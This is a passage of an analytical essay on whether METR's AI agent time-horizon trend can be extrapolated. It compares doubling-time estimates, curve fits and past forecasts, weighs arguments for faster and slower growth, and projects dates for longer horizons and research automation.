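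An employer cannot use METR's graph to predict when agents will meet the 98 percent standard. At that success rate, extending Opus 4.5's curve gives a horizon of about 22 seconds, and Ord's model gives about eight minutes. Both are extrapolations. The first depends on a few odd failures on very short tasks, and the second assumes a constant failure rate, but the rate in METR's data is not constant. An employer who needs 98 percent has to test the agent on the actual work. Even with no failures, the agent would have to complete about 150 varied tasks before the employer could be 95 percent confident that its success rate was at least 98 percent.

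## Whether the doubling rate can be extrapolated

An employer can test today's agents on the actual work, but nobody can test the agents of 2028. To say what those agents will do, people extend METR's line, which requires four premises:

1. On a logarithmic scale, the horizons of past frontier models lie on a straight line.
2. The slope of the line is stable, so the next doublings will take about as long as the last ones.
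3. On tasks longer than those METR has used so far, human time keeps the same relation to AI difficulty.
4. Gains on the test suite carry over into work.

OpenAI's figures on its researchers' tasks bear on the fourth premise. Agents' time horizons on those tasks are much shorter than on METR's suite, though the 50 percent horizon has grown at a similar pace. The other three premises concern the trend line itself.

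### Whether the line is straight

METR fitted three kinds of curve to the time horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025. An exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing. When only the early part of a logistic curve is available, small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it doesn't show that there is none.

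Nguyen and Fithian call the exponential growth "entirely empirical" because METR calculates the horizons without using release dates. No theory requires horizons to double at a steady rate, so only the data can support the trend. Jonas Moss concludes that METR's data cannot distinguish exponential growth from other trajectories.

A rough calculation compares two curves that both reach 45 hours in November 2026, about where METR's latest projection implies the trend stands. On the accelerating curve, each doubling takes 5 percent less time than the one before, and the latest took 3.6 months. On the broken line, horizons doubled every seven months until September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and every 3.6 months after that.

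| Model | METR's horizon | Accelerating curve | Broken line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 2 s | 1.5 s | 1.3 s |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 min | 3.2 min | 2.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | about 1 h | 1 h 14 min | 48 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 h | 7 h 45 min | 7 h 10 min |

The accelerating curve and the broken line both stay within a factor of 1.7 of every measurement, while the choice of tasks alone can often move a model's horizon by a factor of two. The two also give similar near-term forecasts, with agents completing tasks of one working year (2,000 hours) half the time by April 2028 on the accelerating curve and by July 2028 on the broken line. But the accelerating curve becomes vertical in 2032, and if the doubling time returned to seven months now, the broken line would not reach one working year until January 2030.

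Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) more systematically compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbolic one. Epoch fitted each curve to the earlier data, predicted the later data, then added one observation and repeated the procedure. It judged the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months. It ran this test on METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

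On every measure except WeirdML, progress since 2023 sped up rather than following a single straight line. Across these three measures, two lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On any single measure, however, several upward-bending curves fit about as well, so Epoch says it cannot give a precise growth rate.

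The first premise is therefore only roughly true. A straight line summarizes the six years fairly well but misses a change of pace around 2024. Epoch's method also works best for forecasts a few months ahead, where the competing curves hardly differ.

### One graph, several doubling times

METR has published several doubling times based on different models and tasks. The 89-day figure comes from its January 2026 announcement of TH1.1, and the latest figure comes from Kinniment and colleagues in November.

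| Models released | Task suite | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | TH1 | 207 days (interval 166 to 240) |
| 2019 to 2025 | TH1.1, with TH1 horizons for the oldest models | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | TH1 | 165 days |
| Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | TH1 | 109 days |
| Since 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days |
| Latest estimate, November 2026 | TH1.1 with TH2 | 3.6 months, about 110 days (interval 2.1 to 4.9 months) |

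Other readings of the graph give a doubling time of about four months, the figure Newsroom America reports. Over a year, horizons grow by a factor of 3.4 if they double every 207 days, by 10 if they double every 110 days and by 17 if they double every 89 days.

The starting date accounts for much of the difference. The following figures all end with Claude Opus 4.5 and its TH1.1 horizon of 320 minutes, as METR published it in January 2026, and connect it directly to a single earlier model:

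| Starting model | Its horizon | Doubling time up to Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 2 s | 187 days |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 min | 151 days |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 min | 93 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 57 min | 110 days |

The fastest doubling rate comes from starting the trend line at GPT-4o. Horizons had hardly grown in the 14 months before that model, so the line includes the recovery but not the slowdown. It is unclear how much growth slowed, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o both have horizons between 2 and 30 minutes, a range where the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI.

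METR fits its trend lines to few models. For TH1.1, its revised task suite, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models that had a TH1 estimate. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and some were too far behind the best models to affect the trend. With so few models, the rate for a single year is uncertain. In August 2025, Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 so far and 185 days for 2024, against 210 historically. Five months later, the estimate from TH1.1 was 89 days for the period since 2024.

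Errors in the human times matter less here, since Reich's re-analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. The larger problem is that the latest estimate of the doubling time ranges from 2.1 to 4.9 months. Over a year, the time horizon would grow 52-fold at the fast end of that range and 5-fold at the slow end.

### Last year's forecasts, checked

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. If horizons double every D days, the forecast for the later model is 2^(346/D) hours:

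| Doubling time | Horizon expected in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.2 h |
| 131 days | 6.2 h |
| 110 days | 8.9 h |
| 89 days | 14.8 h |
| METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h (interval 5 to 66) |

With the 2025 paper's main estimate of a 207-day doubling time, the forecast is nearly two doublings too low. It lies outside METR's interval, and even the lowest of Alexander Barry's alternative estimates for Opus 4.6, 6 hours 49 minutes, is twice as high. The long-run rate therefore underpredicted growth over this year, whichever method is used.

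The 89-day rate comes closest, but a forecaster in early 2025 could not have used it, because METR calculated it in January 2026, partly from models released during the year in question. According to *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post from early 2026, METR's original report did mention, based on six data points, that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024. A forecast using that range would have been between 5 and 14 hours, which contains METR's estimate. All but the fastest of the rates above would have given forecasts below that estimate.

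A year later, another forecaster made the same mistake out of caution. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR saw that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median guess to 24 hours because the recent pace might be faster. A month later she published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's trend line had reached about 45 hours by November.

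Forecasts of much faster growth did badly too. After GPT-5 came out, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that the model's 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes. Another forum user replied that this was strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential line in the scenario *AI 2027*, which projected four hours for the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes. METR then put Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in the spring of 2026, only a few months later than the scenario projected, but by then the scenario's projection was higher. According to Naam, it had agents completing tasks that take months by late 2026, while he estimates the actual 80 percent horizon at about nine hours.

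Of the forecasts compared here, the one that extended the recent pace was more accurate than both the six-year average and the accelerating scenario. But developers were scaling up the same training method throughout these two years, so the comparison gives little evidence about what happens when that method stops producing gains or a better one replaces it.

### The case for faster growth

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, is the best-known proponent of faster-than-exponential growth. It argues in part that an agent that can work for a month has already learned to plan, keep notes and recover from mistakes, so going from one month to two should require fewer new skills than going from one hour to two. An agent that could do everything people can do would succeed at tasks of any length that people can manage, so its horizon would have no upper limit. Steady exponential growth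 would never produce an unlimited horizon.

If each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take a finite total time. With a first doubling of four months and a 10 percent reduction each time, the total is 4 / 0.1 = 40 months. With a 5 percent reduction, it is 80 months. The projected date of an infinite time horizon is therefore very sensitive to the percentage reduction, which nobody can measure well. At 5 percent, the first three doublings would take 4.0, 3.8 and 3.6 months. These differ by about six days each, and METR cannot date doublings to within a week.

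The other part of the argument is that AI will speed up AI research, so better agents will produce the next agents sooner. The best evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published in November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at the company from August to October with access to internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but calls that share very uncertain.

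The evidence for a speed-up is weaker when only public models are counted. Mowshowitz grants that those models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading. Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times, and including newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9 times.

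METR's horizons do not yet show such an acceleration. If they depended on capability in the same way as Anthropic's index does, a speed-up of 1.9 times would cut the earlier doubling time of 89 to 109 days to between 47 and 57 days. The November estimate is about 110 days, and even the lower end of its interval is 64 days. The speed-up may be largely confined to models Anthropic has not released, it may reflect one company catching up with its rivals, or METR's estimates may be too noisy to reveal it. Naam favours the second explanation for much of the public record. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

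That conflicts with METR's conclusion, and outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic, which had the right to censor confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It adds that the estimate could be too low if automating more of the research speeds up progress further.

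Forecasters have revised their predictions substantially in response to this evidence. The AI Futures Project published shorter timelines soon after the report. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with shortening them but, unlike the Project, puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 below 50 percent.

### The case for slower growth

The strongest reason to expect a slowdown is that developers may have benefited from a one-time opportunity to scale up reinforcement learning. Until 2024, they spent very little computing power on it, so they could increase that amount tenfold twice at little cost. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 0.1 percent of the computing power used for the rest of training. Two tenfold increases bring it to 10 percent and raise the total cost of training by about a tenth. A third brings it to 100 percent and nearly doubles the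 total cost. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole training budget.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* expected the doubling time to return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would still leave horizons about ten times longer than two years of doubling every seven months, a gain equal to about two more years at the slower pace. If progress depends on computing power, it would later slow further. The post estimates that continued growth in training would cost trillions of dollars after 2030, so companies would have to expand more slowly.

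One commenter on the post thought that the slowdown had already begun, because the 80 percent horizons looked flat after GPT-4, rose fast as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to the earlier slope after o3. The 2025 figures fit this account: the 80 percent horizon rose only from 20 minutes for o3 in April to 27 for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. But Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours a few months later, which amounts to 3.6 doublings in about a year since o3, or one every 100 days. The pause was either brief or an artefact of METR's curve fitting, which kept 80 percent horizons too short until March 2026. By November 2026 the overall doubling time was still near 3.6 months, and its interval did not extend to seven months. The predicted slowdown had not begun by then, though it could still come in 2027.

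A second argument concerns the cost of running agents. Toby Ord argues that recent gains have come mainly from inference scaling, or letting a model use more computation on each problem after training. Greenblatt has disputed this. The question matters because the time-horizon graph does not show cost. METR limits the text each agent may process and checks that the limit did not hold the agent back, so a model that needs ten times as much computation for the same result can get the same horizon.

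Suppose each doubling of spending per task adds half a doubling to the horizon. If horizons double every four months and spending per task grows fourfold a year, then one of the year's three doublings comes from spending. When users stop paying more per task, two doublings a year remain, and the doubling time rises from four months to six. If spending accounted for two of the three doublings, the doubling time would rise to twelve months.

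Nobody has published these shares for METR's suite. Total spending is rising. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents reached $2,400 at list prices in October 2026, up 62 percent in a month, and the 90th percentile was $23,000. Much of this increase may come from running more agents at once, which raises total spending without making any one task more expensive.

The objection also affects the commercial value of a given horizon. At $75 an hour, a person's twelve-hour task costs $900. An agent that does the task for $50 saves money even at a 50 percent success rate, while one that needs $2,000 has the same horizon but no commercial use. If the cost per hour of human work replaced rises along with the horizon, the trend could continue while the range of tasks worth delegating stopped growing.

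Training tasks could also run out. Reinforcement learning needs problems that a computer can score, and longer problems are harder to write and limit developers to fewer attempts. Even METR's suite has few realistic tasks above 16 hours, and developers need far more of them for training.

Epoch AI's results support this indirectly. The three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is automatic and developers have focused their training. WeirdML showed no acceleration. On that benchmark, models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, a setting that developers have not trained for. Epoch AI notes that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The results suggest that agents improved fastest where developers trained them, but they do not show that the supply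 of training tasks is close to exhausted.

Contrary to all of these arguments, METR found in its study at Anthropic that no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress in the next twelve months. According to Infobae, METR says its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study and that it has no confidence in this conclusion.

### Tasks longer than a day

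Even if agents' ability keeps improving at a constant rate, the horizon may not keep doubling at a constant rate. In Nguyen and Fithian's model, the horizon is the human time t at which a = b · f(log₂ t), where a is the agent's ability, b the shared slope and f the function that converts human time to AI difficulty. If ability grows by g a month, then

doubling time = b · f′ / g

where f′ is the steepness of f at the horizon. METR's straight line assumes that f′ is the same everywhere, which Nguyen and Fithian warn against assuming beyond their longest task, of 30 hours.

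The warning now applies to the newest models. Suppose that the horizon is 45 hours in November 2026, ability keeps growing as before, and the doubling time with the old steepness is 3.6 months. The time to reach 200 hours then depends on f alone:

| Steepness of f beyond 45 hours | Doubling time | 200-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Half as steep | 1.8 months | March 2027 |
| Unchanged | 3.6 months | July 2027 |
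| Twice as steep | 7.2 months | March 2028 |

If the AI Futures Project is right that long tasks need few skills beyond those medium tasks need, f flattens and horizons rise sharply without much new ability. If long tasks depend more on judgement, other people and expensive experiments, f gets steeper. The weaker results on the costlier tasks in TH2 suggest that at least some long tasks are harder than their human time implies.

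This question is hard to answer with TH2, because almost all of its human times are estimates. If METR's staff estimate 200 hours for tasks that would take people 100, agents will pass more "200-hour" tasks than they should, and f will look flatter than it is. An error in the human times and a real change in f look the same in the data. To tell them apart, METR would have to pay people to attempt many of these tasks, each of which would take weeks.

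### Projections from the line

Kinniment and colleagues extend the line to a 200-hour horizon in July 2027. At 3.6 months per doubling, a horizon of about 45 hours in late November 2026 grows to 200 hours in just under eight months. At 2.1 or 4.9 months per doubling, the ends of METR's interval, the date would be April or October 2027. If the 45-hour estimate is also wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the range widens to between February 2027 and March 2028.

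The projection ends at the length of TH2's longest tasks, but TH1.1 became unreliable at about half the length of its longest task. If the same were true of TH2, it would become unreliable at a little over 100 hours, which the projection reaches in spring 2027. METR would then need a third suite to confirm the rest of its projection.

Others use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate horizons that METR has not measured. Naam's rule of thumb is that the 80 percent horizon doubles with every five index points. Benjamin Todd similarly used Anthropic's internal index to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours.

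The rule works for the models it was fitted to because both numbers are close to linear in the same underlying ability. For a model 15 points above the last one METR measured reliably, five points per doubling gives a horizon 8 times longer, four points gives 13 times, and six points gives 5.7 times. The greater risk is the one Nguyen and Fithian warn about. The index contains no human times, so if the relation between time and difficulty changes for tasks longer than a day, the index will keep rising smoothly but the true horizon will no longer follow it. Todd's figure agrees well with METR's trend, but this is weak confirmation, because any such change would affect both calculations in much the same way.

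### From a horizon to a date for automation

On self-contained software and research tasks that a program can score, the horizons of the best agents have recently doubled every three to five months. It is reasonable to expect another doubling or two on these tasks at roughly that pace, because the competing curves hardly differ over so short a period.

A date for automation needs more than this. Even for one milestone, a working month of 167 hours, the answer depends on which horizon one extends:

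| Horizon | Level in late 2026 | Doubling time | Reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's suite, 50 percent | about 45 h | 3.6 months | June 2027 |
| METR's suite, 80 percent, inferred from the Epoch index | about 9 h | 3.6 months | February 2028 |
| OpenAI researchers' tasks, 50 percent | about 2 h 15 min | 5 months | spring 2029 |
| OpenAI researchers' tasks, 80 percent | about 16 min | hardly any growth since March | no date |

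All four rows are extrapolations well beyond the measurements, and the two for OpenAI are based on only a few success rates. Even so, they show that the choice of success rate and type of work moves the projected date by two years or more, about as much as the dispute over the growth rate does.

When METR first published the graph, many readers took it to confirm that AI capable of replacing most workers would arrive within five years. Second Thoughts replied that the study provided little evidence about that, except against the most aggressive forecasts. The Star likewise criticizes both optimists who see general intelligence close at hand and pessimists who see catastrophe for reading too much into the graph. Nguyen and Fithian credit the graph with helping to build support for slowing down AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

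Forecasting automation also requires predicting the effects of a given horizon, and the one such prediction that can be checked so far appears to have been far off. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* guessed that horizons of about six months, which it expected in early 2028 at the current pace, would let AI companies roughly double the speed of their own research. METR estimated a speed-up of roughly that size at Anthropic in October 2026, when the horizon on its suite was about a working week. The two speed-ups may not measure quite the same thing, and METR's figure could be too high. But if it is roughly right, the speed-up came more than a year early, at a horizon some twenty times shorter than expected, and mostly through AI assistance to researchers.
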